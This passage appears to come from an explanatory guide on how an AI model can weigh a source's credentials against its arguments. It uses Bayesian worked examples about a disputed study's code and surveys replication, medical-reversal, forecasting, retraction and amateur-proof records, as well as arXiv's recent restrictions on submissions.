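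"More likely than not" is also a low standard. To be 95% sure of the blogger's claim, the assistant would need a ratio of 76, which requires a false-acceptance rate of about 1.2%. Even the rerun's rate of 2% is too high.

### Does a good argument make credentials irrelevant?

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that someone who fully knows an argument has very little left to learn from the arguer's credentials. One piece of evidence screens off another if knowing the first makes the second irrelevant.

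Yudkowsky imagines Arthur, who hears surprising statements about rocks from Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Neither gives reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's statement is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. He also hears David give a detailed, referenced argument about physics and Ernie give a poor one, and again assigns 90% and 10%. Authority and argument seem to work the same way until Arthur learns more. Barry and Charles then produce equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have similar credentials. Barry now has at most a small advantage over Charles, while David is still far ahead of Ernie.

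Yudkowsky explains the difference with a causal graph:

truth of the claim → quality of the arguments → what experts believe

If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet those arguments come to believe it. Someone who knows only what the experts believe can infer that good arguments probably exist, and from this that the claim is probably true. Someone who already has the arguments doesn't need the inference. In symbols:

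P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

His illustration is a lawn sprinkler that is on for 10% of the night and makes the sidewalk slippery 90% of the time it runs. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery sidewalk is 9%. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it.

The graph fits part of the dispute about the memory course. The psychologists based their belief that the course worked on their program's output. If the assistant knows that the program swapped the two groups, it learns nothing more from four qualified people having believed the output. Their belief would still be some evidence if it also had another cause, such as earlier trials of the same course, but the graph would then need another arrow.

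Yudkowsky's argument applies only to hearers who can follow the technical case. Anyone else can't evaluate the case, so whether to believe it depends on who is speaking. He also concedes that nobody can completely stop relying on authority, because a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions that come from thirty years of experience. He would therefore trust a statement about Bayesian probability slightly more if it came from E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than if he had made it himself. But he had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and there he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's authority.

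Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that the conditions are often met. One commented that the arguments people present are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments. In 2024 another reader replied that much of the public now trusts experts too little, because audiences overestimate their ability to follow technical arguments. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and someone who checks only part of it may miss the flaw. The assistant's first reading of the blogger's post has this problem. Yudkowsky's formula applies to someone who knows how good the argument is, but the assistant knows only that the argument passed that first reading.

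### How much of an expert's lead remains

Suppose a statistician makes the same claim about the psychologists' code and gives the same argument. She is right 80% of the time when she makes claims of this kind. The assistant uses the same two checks, with the same error rates.

| What the assistant knows | Blogger | Statistician | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only who made the claim | 20.0% | 80.0% | 60.0 |
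| The argument passed a reading | 42.9% | 92.3% | 49.4 |
| The argument passed a rerun | 91.8% | 99.4% | 7.6 |
| The argument failed a rerun | 2.5% | 29.0% | 26.5 |

How far the argument screens off the credential therefore depends on how well the assistant has checked the argument. The gap between the statistician and the blogger is 49 points if the assistant has only read the argument, and 8 points if it has rerun the code. If no false claim could pass the check, both probabilities would be 100% and the statistician's credential would add nothing. The statistician's word alone (80%) is better evidence than the blogger's argument after a reading (43%), but worse than the same argument after a rerun (92%).

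The statistician's odds are 16 times the blogger's in every row, because the same likelihood ratio multiplies both. This difference matters less for most decisions when both claims are nearly certain. A parent deciding whether to pay for a memory course can treat 92% and 99% alike, but a hospital deciding whether to withdraw a drug might not, because the chance of a mistake is about fifteen times higher with the blogger.

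The last row shows why a failed argument shouldn't be treated as a refutation. The checks reject 10% of true claims, perhaps because the person making the claim explained it badly. After a failed rerun, the blogger's claim is very unlikely to be true, but the statistician's still has a 29% chance of being true.

The table assumes that false claims by bloggers and statisticians are equally easy to catch, which may not be true. A statistician's mistakes are probably subtler than a careless blogger's, and someone who sets out to deceive will write an argument meant to survive inspection. The assistant therefore has to estimate the false-acceptance rate from claims like the one it is assessing.

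### Experts who know more and experts who judge better

A distinction in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004) helps explain why some of the expert's lead remains. The paper is about how objective chances, such as the chance that a coin lands heads, should guide belief. It distinguishes experts who deserve deference because they have more evidence from those who are better at judging what the evidence supports. Yudkowsky's two concessions closely match this distinction, since an expert's counterevidence is additional evidence and intuition built up over thirty years is a skill in judging it.

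An expert can give the assistant evidence. For example, one of the psychologists may know that the data file arrived with its labels reversed and that the suspicious line corrects them. Before she mentions this, her confidence in the study is a reason for the assistant to hesitate. After that, the assistant can check the file, so her confidence hardly matters.

An expert can't share her judgment with the assistant the way she can share papers. Suppose the question is whether better scores on word lists mean better memory in daily life. Even if she and the assistant have read all the same papers, she might still be the better judge of what they show. The assistant can depend less on her skill only if someone breaks the judgment into steps that anyone can check. Programs and proofs already consist of such steps, so rerunning the code greatly reduces the credential's value. An essay about whether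 word lists measure memory reduces it much less, even if it is just as well argued.

The distinction also affects which of an expert's opinions the assistant should look for, because an excellent judge of evidence may not have seen the piece that matters. The published article gives the psychologists' opinion from before the blogger's post. The assistant would learn more from their opinion now that they have seen the line, so it should look for a reply.

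A simpler policy is to adopt whatever probability an expert states. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, calls this a popular idea about how to respond to ideal experts, but the usual Bayesian model of it runs into difficulties, especially when the person deferring is not ideal. According to *Deference done better*, the most popular principles of deference also become inconsistent when applied to experts who are unsure of their own expertise. The paper instead proposes that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision using their opinions rather than one's own.

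### When the assistant can only read about the evidence

An assistant that cannot run the code may have only the blogger's word that the result reversed. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how to fit such second-hand evidence into Bayes' rule. Their model has three parts: whether the hypothesis is true, whether the source is reliable, and what the source reports. The probability of the report if the hypothesis is true is an average over the two kinds of source:

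P(report | H) = P(report | H, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | H, unreliable) × P(unreliable)

The same sum, calculated as if the hypothesis were false, gives the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The ratio therefore combines source and content in a single number by multiplication, so strong evidence makes more difference when it comes from a reliable source.

Doubt about a source limits how much its report can change a belief, however impressive the evidence it describes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the blogger is reliable. A reliable blogger reports the result of a rerun correctly, while an unreliable one is equally likely to report a reversal or no reversal, whatever happened. If the result reverses, the chance that the blogger reports a reversal is 80%, which is 60% plus half of the remaining 40%. If it doesn't, the chance is 20%. The likelihood ratio is 4, so an assistant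 that started at 50% can reach at most 80%. Describing a far more thorough test wouldn't raise that limit, because the doubt is about the blogger. If the assistant runs the code itself, its confidence depends on its own reliability instead.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people combine source and content in this way. In one experiment, 97 school students in South Wales read short dialogues, including one in which a man says that a drug is safe because experiments found no side effects. The dialogue varied in whether there had been one experiment or fifty, and in whether the man had read this in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced his listener should be. The better source and the larger number of experiments each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

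In another experiment, 120 undergraduates at Cardiff University rated their belief that an energy drink works, before and after reading a message about it. The message came from a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The strongest version described the ingredients and cited independent tests, a weaker one quoted athletes, and the weakest praised the bubbles and the name. The source made a statistically significant difference only when the message quoted athletes.

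The result for the strongest message shouldn't reassure anyone, even though it looks like argument screening off authority. The students couldn't examine the tests, and whoever wrote the email could have invented a 6% improvement in running speed as easily as a quotation from a tennis player. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

### Expertise, honesty and bias

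People can be unreliable sources because they don't know the truth or because they won't tell it. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion*, therefore built a model with separate variables for expertise and trustworthiness. In two experiments, people's ratings of claims backed by an expert were broadly consistent with the model's predictions. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, report that in this work and a related study by Madsen, the models accounted for 85–90% of the variation in average ratings between conditions. The fit is good, but averages hide how much individuals differ, and the results don't show whether reasoning this way leads people to the truth.

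Young and de‐Wit added bias to the earlier models. They imagine a politician who has defended one disastrous policy of their party after another. Most people would expect this politician to praise a successful party policy too. But if the listener put the past defences down to ignorance or dishonesty, the earlier models would predict that the politician will be wrong again and criticise it. In the new model, a fully biased source supports its own side whatever the truth is, so the listener learns nothing from that support. In a study with 145 British participants, the model's average predictions were within 10 percentage points of people's average answers in every condition.

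Bias affects how much the psychologists' reply to the blogger should count. Suppose researchers accused of a serious error defend their result 95% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A defence then favours the study by a ratio of only about 1.2. They admit the error in the remaining 5% and 20% of cases, so an admission counts against the study by a ratio of 4. A defence can still be strong evidence if it includes something the assistant can check, such as the later line that swaps the labels back.

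### Judging a source by what it says

Assistants often know nothing about a source except what it has written. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a claim is also evidence about the person making it. In the model, a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. When someone says something improbable, the listener should raise the probability of the claim but lower the probability that the speaker is reliable.

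Suppose a stranger is 60% likely to be reliable and makes a claim that the assistant considers 10% likely. After hearing it, the assistant should think the claim 31% likely and the stranger 23% likely to be reliable. If the claim had been 90% likely at the start, the probability that the stranger is reliable would have risen to 73%. If the assistant checks the improbable claim and finds it true, that probability rises to 75%.

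If an assistant wrongly considers a true claim improbable and never checks, it will trust everyone who makes the claim less, and then give too little weight to whatever else they say. Lackey's closed communities could keep their beliefs in this way while following Bayes' rule exactly. The coin-flipping assumption also makes it too easy for deceivers to earn trust by repeating things that everyone already believes.

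People seem to judge sources by what they say. In an experiment by Collins and colleagues, 131 participants rated the reliability of people such as a nurse or a drug addict before and after reading something the person had said. On a scale from 0 to 10, ratings rose by about 0.5 after an expected claim and fell by about 1.1 after an unexpected one. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 79 new participants, the rise appeared again, but the fall was too small to distinguish from no change. In *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, 29 participants gave credibility ratings, and the plausibility of a statement affected those ratings more than the speaker's described expertise did.

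Collins and colleagues also found that people lowered their belief in a claim when an unreliable person made it. This contradicts Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which such a person's word is at worst no evidence either way. It fits a rival model by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, in which a source can be wrong more often than chance. A used-car dealer who recommends the car he most wants to get rid of is such a source. But someone who knows nothing about cough remedies has no tendency to pick the wrong one. An assistant should count a person's word against a claim only if it has a reason to think the person tends to be wrong, such as the dealer's motive, and the lack of a degree isn't such a reason.

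### What if the inputs are guesses?

All these calculations need numbers that the assistant may not have. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian approach does not provide a way to judge a source's initial reliability. If the assistant gives a figure of "92%" without saying where it came from, critics can rightly say that it merely makes a guess look precise.

Declining to calculate doesn't avoid the guess, however. Someone who sides with the journal even after the blogger's argument has passed a check is acting as if the false-acceptance rate were too high or the base rate too low for the argument to win. The calculation at least makes the assumption visible. It also lets the assistant find out whether the assumption matters, by changing the inputs and seeing whether the conclusion changes. With the pass rate for true claims kept at 90%, the probability that the blogger is right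 comes out as follows:

| Base rate for such claims | 30% false acceptance | 10% false acceptance | 2% false acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 70% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 83% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 92% |
| 40% | 67% | 86% | 97% |

If the rerun is as good as assumed, the blogger is probably right in every row. This holds unless fewer than about one in 46 such claims are right. The assistant can therefore say that the study is probably wrong without knowing the base rate precisely, though it can't honestly choose between 70% and 97%. If it has only read the post, the answer depends on the base rate, so it should either find a better check or say that it can't tell.

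The pass rate for true claims matters much less. If the rerun passed only 60% of them instead of 90%, the probability that the blogger is right would fall from 92% to 88%. The assistant should worry more about the 2% pass rate for false claims, because it is easy to underestimate how often a check goes wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant has misunderstood how the data file codes the two groups, and that if it has, its rerun passes false claims as often as the reading did. The rerun then passes 4.8% of false claims overall instead of 2%, and the probability that the blogger is right falls from 92% to 82%.

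## How often institutions and independent claimants are wrong

The blogger's 92% chance of being right after a successful rerun depended on assuming that one in five such claims is right to begin with. Nobody has measured that share, but researchers have measured related ones, such as how often published findings hold up in a second study and how often amateurs' proofs are correct. Those figures run from below 1% to about half, so an assistant that picked among them carelessly could justify almost any answer.

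### Right overall and right in a dispute

Most records show how often a source is right overall, but an assistant with two conflicting sources needs to know how often each is right when they disagree. Suppose an institution publishes 10,000 findings, 9,500 of them right, and critics dispute 1,000 of the findings. If the critics choose at random, about 50 of the disputed findings will be wrong, and the institution will be right in 95% of disputes, the same as its overall rate. If they read closely and dispute weak work, 300 of the disputed findings might be wrong, and the institution will be right in only 70% of disputes. If they dispute whatever they dislike, however well supported, only 2 might be wrong, and the institution will be right in 99.8% of disputes.

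The two sides' error rates don't have to add up to 100%, because both can be wrong. If the memory course does nothing, the psychologists who say it helps and a critic who says it does harm are both wrong.

### Findings that fail to replicate

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, for which they repeated 100 psychology studies with new data. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect (one that chance alone would seldom produce), but only 36% of the replications did.

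The newest and broadest results come from SCORE, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026), 865 researchers analysed nearly 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), SCORE teams tried to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 of those papers, published in 54 journals. The teams used the original materials where they could, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. Most replications were large enough that they would almost certainly have detected an effect of the original size.

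When each paper is counted once, 49.3% of the replications found a significant effect in the original direction, 40.4% found no significant effect, and 9.7% found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Replication rates in the six disciplines ranged from 42.5% to 63.1%, but the highest rates came from small samples. Among disciplines with more than 20 replicated papers, the range was 42.5% to 49%. According to The New York Times (2026), Tim Parker, a biologist who had no part in the project, said the low rate was in line with earlier, smaller studies.

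A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The second study may have missed a real effect or differed from the first in some way that mattered. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. The SCORE teams applied 13 measures and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest came from pooling the old and new data, so the original results counted toward their own replication. The sample is also limited, because the teams chose papers mostly at random but could finish only the replications for which they had the people and equipment.

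Even so, if an assistant knows nothing else about a positive finding in a social science journal, "about half" is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it will replicate. The assistant should be more doubtful about the size of the effect. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so a typical effect that had seemed to explain about 6% of the differences between people explained about 1%. A parent who asks how much the memory course will help should probably expect less than the published figure, even if the psychologists' code has no bug.

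Someone who had predicted that all 164 findings would fail would have been right about half the time without reading any of them, while someone who had claimed that every effect ran the other way, as the blogger does about the memory course, would have been right about a tenth of the time. A reversed result can also have many causes besides a bug, including chance and differences between the people studied, so coding errors have probably reversed the results of well under a tenth of papers.

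To earn credit for skill, a critic has to predict which findings will fail. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers tested whether people without a background in social science could do this. They gave 233 people plain descriptions of 27 studies that other teams had already tried to replicate. Participants who saw only the descriptions predicted the outcome correctly 59% of the time, and those who were also told the strength of the original statistical evidence did so 67% of the time. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes similar work in SCORE on how well people and machines predict replication.

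The laypeople's 59% is one of the few accuracy figures for people without standing that counts their wrong judgments as well as their right ones. It's only slightly better than guessing. But it may understate what a good independent critic can do, because the researchers chose the studies that the laypeople judged, whereas the blogger chose one study out of thousands, presumably because something in it looked wrong.

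### Medical practices that trials overturned

Doctors sometimes adopt a treatment widely before anyone has tested it in a large randomised trial. For years many prescribed hormones to women after menopause, partly to protect their hearts. In 2002 researchers at the Women's Health Initiative stopped a major trial of a common hormone combination early because women taking it were having more heart attacks, strokes and breast cancers than women taking a placebo.

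*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues, 2019) found such reversals in about one in eight of the more than 3,000 trials it covered. But many of those trials tested new treatments, so they couldn't produce reversals because doctors hadn't adopted the treatments yet. *A Decade of Reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) used a better denominator, the 363 articles from ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice, 138 (38%) supported it, and the rest were inconclusive.

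Neither figure is the share of all medical practices that are wrong. Researchers usually test an established practice because somebody doubts it, so they don't run trials on whether surgeons should stop severe bleeding. Prasad's 40% is therefore fairly close to the rate an assistant needs, which is how often an institution turns out to be wrong when someone challenges it.

The person who doubted the practice was usually a researcher who could persuade a funder and an ethics board that the doubt was worth years of work. Most doubts never get that far, and the ones that do are surely better on average. An assistant could reasonably start with a roughly 40% chance that a practice is wrong if a large trial is about to test it, but it would be a mistake to start there because a popular video calls the practice useless.

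### Expert forecasts

Forecasts are an unusually good record of how often people are wrong, because the outcome eventually shows who was right and a researcher who asks everyone the same questions in advance can count every miss. Philip Tetlock did this with 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, they did worse than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. They did about as well outside their specialities as within them.

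In Tetlock's study, specialists easily beat undergraduates who had read short briefings on the same questions. So although people often cite the study as a reason to ignore experts, it gives less support to ignoring them in favour of amateurs. It does suggest that detailed knowledge of one country adds little to forecasts of its politics several years ahead if the forecaster already follows the news closely.

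Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency held between 2011 and 2015. After each year the organisers picked out the most accurate 2%, most of whom stayed well ahead in the following years, which would not have happened if they had only been lucky. Many of them had no professional standing in the subjects they forecast, so for this kind of question a person can earn trust through a track record alone, as long as somebody records the misses as well as the successes.

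### Retractions

A journal retracts a paper by formally withdrawing it as unreliable. In 2018 *Science* put the retraction rate at about 4 in every 10,000 papers. Richard Van Noorden reported in *Nature* that publishers issued more than 10,000 retractions in 2023, a record, and that the rate had passed 20 in every 10,000.

These retraction rates are tiny compared with a replication rate of about half. Journals, with good reason, don't retract a paper just because a later study disagrees with it. Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall (2012) examined 2,047 retracted papers in biology and medicine and attributed 67% of the retractions to misconduct and 21% to error. The retraction rate therefore mostly reflects how often someone catches serious misconduct and a journal acts on it, so a field with more retractions may just have more people looking for it.

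A retraction is strong evidence that a finding is false, but an assistant learns almost nothing from the lack of one. Even if journals retracted 2% of false findings and no true ones, 98% of the false findings would remain unretracted. If the psychologists point out that nobody has retracted their paper, the assistant should hardly change what it believes about the course.

### Errors in the longest proof

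Mathematicians expect more of a published proof than psychologists expect of a published experiment, and their conclusions hold up better, but mistakes in individual arguments can last for decades. The best evidence comes from the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages.

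In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished rewriting the whole proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes most of the problems found as minor, such as typing errors, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But 34 noteworthy departures from the published record needed resolving. That is about one per 440 pages, and even if each came from a different article, they would affect fewer than 7% of the articles.

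The largest problem was in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that they found the problem and reached the result another way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

An outsider who had spotted the flaw twenty years ago would therefore have been right about the proof, but wrong if they had also claimed that the theorem was false or that the classification had collapsed. When experts have several reasons for a belief, or a good sense of what is true before they can prove it, their conclusions fail less often than their arguments.

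Specialists had been finding errors in the literature on the classification of finite simple groups for years. In *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues thank 18 people by name for reporting mistakes in a newer version of the proof, including John Thompson, one of the architects of the original. The mathematics magazine Plus points out that such corrections appear in a later issue of a journal as an erratum or editor's note, which people in the area will know about but outsiders won't. An assistant may therefore have read the original article without having read the correction.

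### Amateur proofs

The record of independent claimants in mathematics is much worse. In 1908 the Royal Society of Sciences in Göttingen offered 100,000 marks, left by the industrialist Paul Wolfskehl, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In the first year 621 attempts arrived, mostly from amateurs, and thousands more followed. Edmund Landau, a Göttingen professor, had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and his students filled them in. Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, won the prize in 1997.

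None of the first 621 proofs was correct, which puts a rough ceiling of 0.5% on the success rate. At that rate, 621 straight failures would have had less than a 5% chance. But much of the low success rate reflects how hard the problem was. Wiles relied on mathematics that nobody had in 1908, so professionals of the time would have failed too, and several did. Wiles himself announced a proof in 1993 that contained a serious gap, and he needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair it.

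P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, has attracted similar claimants. The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger kept a web page of papers that claimed to settle it, and by 2016 he had listed 116. Roughly half concluded that the two classes of problem are the same and most of the others that they differ, so about fifty had to be wrong whatever the answer is. Experts have accepted none of them. Some of the authors held research posts, so the list isn't purely a record of amateurs, and it includes only the attempts Woeginger heard about.

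P versus NP was still open in late November 2026, according to Maier (2026) in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) also treated it as unsolved, despite the headline. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two related classes, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this problem as an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, long considered a warm-up for it. An assistant that dismissed those two proofs because of Woeginger's list would have used the wrong record, since the companies' methods have almost nothing in common with those of the people he listed.

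Some amateurs have been right. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For decades mathematicians knew only that the answer was between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey, a biologist known for his work on ageing, found a finite network of points that can't be coloured this way with four colours, which raised the minimum to 5. *Coloring Monomial Cayley Graphs* (2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out five colours in October 2026, so the answer is now known to be 6 or 7.

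De Grey had produced a network of 1,581 points, and anyone with suitable software could confirm that four colours weren't enough for it. Marjorie Rice, who had no mathematical training beyond high school, discovered new ways to tile a floor with identical pentagons in the 1970s. David Smith, a retired print technician, found the "hat", a single shape that covers the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and then worked with three academics who helped to prove it. In each case the amateur contributed an explicit example. The Wolfskehl entrants were trying to prove that something could never happen, which usually takes a long argument with many steps that could be wrong.

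If an assistant knows only that an amateur claims a mathematical result, it should expect the result to be wrong. If the amateur offers an example that a computer can test, the assistant should run the test before it thinks about anyone's record.

### Why remembered outsiders mislead

Stories of vindicated outsiders seem to contradict the record of amateur proofs, but nobody tells stories about most of the people who were wrong.

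Suppose 1,000 people challenge an established view and 10 of them are right. Historians write about all 10, and about perhaps 5 of the other 990, the ones who founded a movement or did spectacular harm. Someone who reads these histories meets 15 challengers, 10 of whom were right, and concludes that 67% of challengers are right. The true share is 1%, so the reader's estimate is 67 times too high even if every history is accurate. A reader who applies Bayes' rule to the next challenger would then start with odds of 2 to 1 in favour, when they should be 99 to 1 against.

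The same histories make institutions look worse than they are. The institution was right in the other 990 disputes, but experts rejecting an incorrect theory rarely makes an interesting story. A model trained on books and news articles is trained on more of the same skewed sample that readers see. If it judges institutions by counting the examples of successful outsiders it recalls, it will underestimate them, as readers do.

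Many of the most famous outsiders had credentials. Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed that doctors could prevent deaths in childbirth by washing their hands, was a physician at Vienna's main hospital. Barry Marshall, who argued that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, was a hospital doctor working with an experienced pathologist. Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents drift, had a doctorate and a scientific career, though not in geology. Their colleagues rejected their claims, but Semmelweis and Marshall, at least, were not independent claimants in their fields. Their success is a reason to listen to dissenting experts, but a much weaker reason to listen to people with no training.

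Hindsight also makes the original evidence look better than it was. Ramanujan was an expert before he had any credentials, but Fileva argues in *What Do Experts Know?* that a layperson would have had no good reason to believe in him until mathematicians recognised him. When Ramanujan wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913, Hardy could tell from the formulas that their author was extraordinary. Someone who couldn't read the formulas would have seen only a letter from an unknown clerk, and mathematicians received many letters from unknown people who were wrong.

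An assistant can accept all of this and still give some outsiders a fair chance. If 100 of the 1,000 challengers publish data or code that others can run, and that group includes 8 of the 10 who are right, then 8% of the group are right, compared with 1% of all challengers. The 8% already accounts for the code being published, but not for what happens when the assistant runs it.

### People who check other people's papers

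The blogger is more like the people, many of them unpaid, who look for errors and fraud in published papers than like someone who mails a proof to Göttingen.

Some independent claimants have found serious problems in published research. In 2021 Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, noticed copied text in a study of Covid-19 patients, and patient data that didn't match what the paper said. The study had appeared to show that ivermectin, a drug against parasites, dramatically cut deaths. The server that hosted the study withdrew it, but other researchers had already relied on it in their reviews of the evidence. In January 2024 the biologist Sholto David wrote a blog post about suspicious images in papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston. Within weeks the institute said it was seeking to retract six papers and correct 31.

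Nick Brown, who came to psychology after a career in computing, and James Heathers devised a way to check published averages using only arithmetic, which they described in *The GRIM Test* (2017). If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, the average must be a multiple of 1/20, so it can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47. Brown and Heathers were able to apply the test to 71 psychology articles, and about half contained at least one impossible average. Some of these were probably typing errors that changed nothing important. A reader can confirm that an average is impossible without knowing any psychology or who Brown and Heathers are.

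For a 2016 study, Elisabeth Bik looked through 20,621 biomedical papers by eye for photographs that appeared more than once where they shouldn't have. She, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang agreed that 3.8% of the papers had a problem. The study shows how common these problems were among the papers, but not how often people who accuse a paper are right, because it left out any suspected duplication that didn't convince all three.

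Successful checkers tend to make narrow claims. Lawrence did not need a theory of how viruses work, and the blogger doesn't need a theory of memory. A claim that one line of a program swaps two labels can be wrong in fewer ways than a claim to have overturned a field, and the blogger can test it before posting. The 20% assumed for the blogger therefore seems more realistic than the 1% or less that would fit an amateur proof, and it might even be too low. The famous cases can't settle this because they were selected in the same way as the stories about Semmelweis. Journals rarely publicize the complaints they investigate when they find nothing wrong.

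### How quickly fields expose mistakes

Error rates also depend on how soon someone can discover the error, which varies enormously between fields.

| Kind of claim | What exposes a mistake | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's weather | The weather | A day |
| A bug in published code | A rerun by someone with the data | Hours, once anyone tries |
| An explicit mathematical example | A computer check | Days |
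| A long proof | Expert reading or translation into Lean | Months to decades |
| An established medical practice | A large randomised trial | Years or decades |
| A social science finding | A replication, if anyone attempts one | Years, often never |
| The meaning of a damaged manuscript | A better copy | Possibly never |

Where mistakes surface quickly, people learn from them, and those who keep making them tend to lose their jobs or their audience. A national weather service's forecast for tomorrow therefore deserves a lot of trust, and an amateur who disagrees with it should be able to produce a record of past forecasts. In slower fields, a view can last for decades without anyone testing it properly. Doctors long agreed that hormones helped prevent heart disease, but their experience alone couldn't have separated the effect of the hormones from the better health of the women who chose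 to take them.

In fields where errors come to light slowly, outsiders' mistakes stay hidden too. Someone who rejects the standard view of a manuscript may never face a decisive test, and can keep a following for life. So when an assistant finds that an institution has a weak record in such a field, it shouldn't raise its trust in the institution's critics by as much as it lowers its trust in the institution, and often it should trust both less.

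The wait also makes recent work look more reliable in the records than it will turn out to be, because a paper published last month has had little time to be replicated or retracted.

### What AI has done to the independent record

Until recently, writing something that looked like a research paper took weeks, which limited how many people without training did it. AI has made it much faster, but has also given outsiders far better tools for checking their own work, so the share of them who are right could fall or rise.

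Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers in physics, mathematics and computing post papers before peer review, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Its staff and volunteer moderators received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

arXiv responded with a series of restrictions. In autumn 2025 it announced that review articles and position papers would need peer review before submission. On January 21, 2026, it began to require that first-time submitters find an established author in their field to endorse them. Until then an email address at a university or another reputable institution had been enough, as Library Learning Space (2026) explains. By May it had added a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Times Higher Education's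 *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that after the ban such authors must get each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed outlet first. The bar for punishment is high. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described it to CERN Courier (2026) as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist.

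Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has also limited how much anyone can submit. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the limit, says it allows two submissions per calendar month and three under consideration at once, with rejected papers counting towards the total. She argues that the pace of published science now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

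arXiv's endorsement rule makes a newcomer's first paper there somewhat better evidence than it was, because at least one established author has vouched for the person. It also makes a paper's absence from arXiv weaker evidence against it, because someone with a sound result and no contacts may be unable to post it. *Open Letter* (2026), by an independent researcher, complains of this kind of exclusion. The researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions". An assistant that searches mainly on arXiv will now miss more independent work, including some good work.

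Machine checking can keep independent claimants from announcing false proofs. Maier describes a website where Brilliant, a design-tool company with no standing in complexity theory, has had AI agents working on P versus NP in public since November 22, 2026. A claim counts only if it passes the Lean proof checker. After about twenty hours, 117 agents had produced 457 checked lemmas (small results that might be useful in a larger proof) and refuted five claims. They had not solved the problem, and the site did not claim that they had. The claimants on Woeginger's list, who had no such check, announced 116 answers.

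AI developers have also begun to leave better records than human claimants do. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Within weeks it withdrew three, none of which had come with Lean code, because of a sign error. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. Besides the withdrawn proofs, 14 needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

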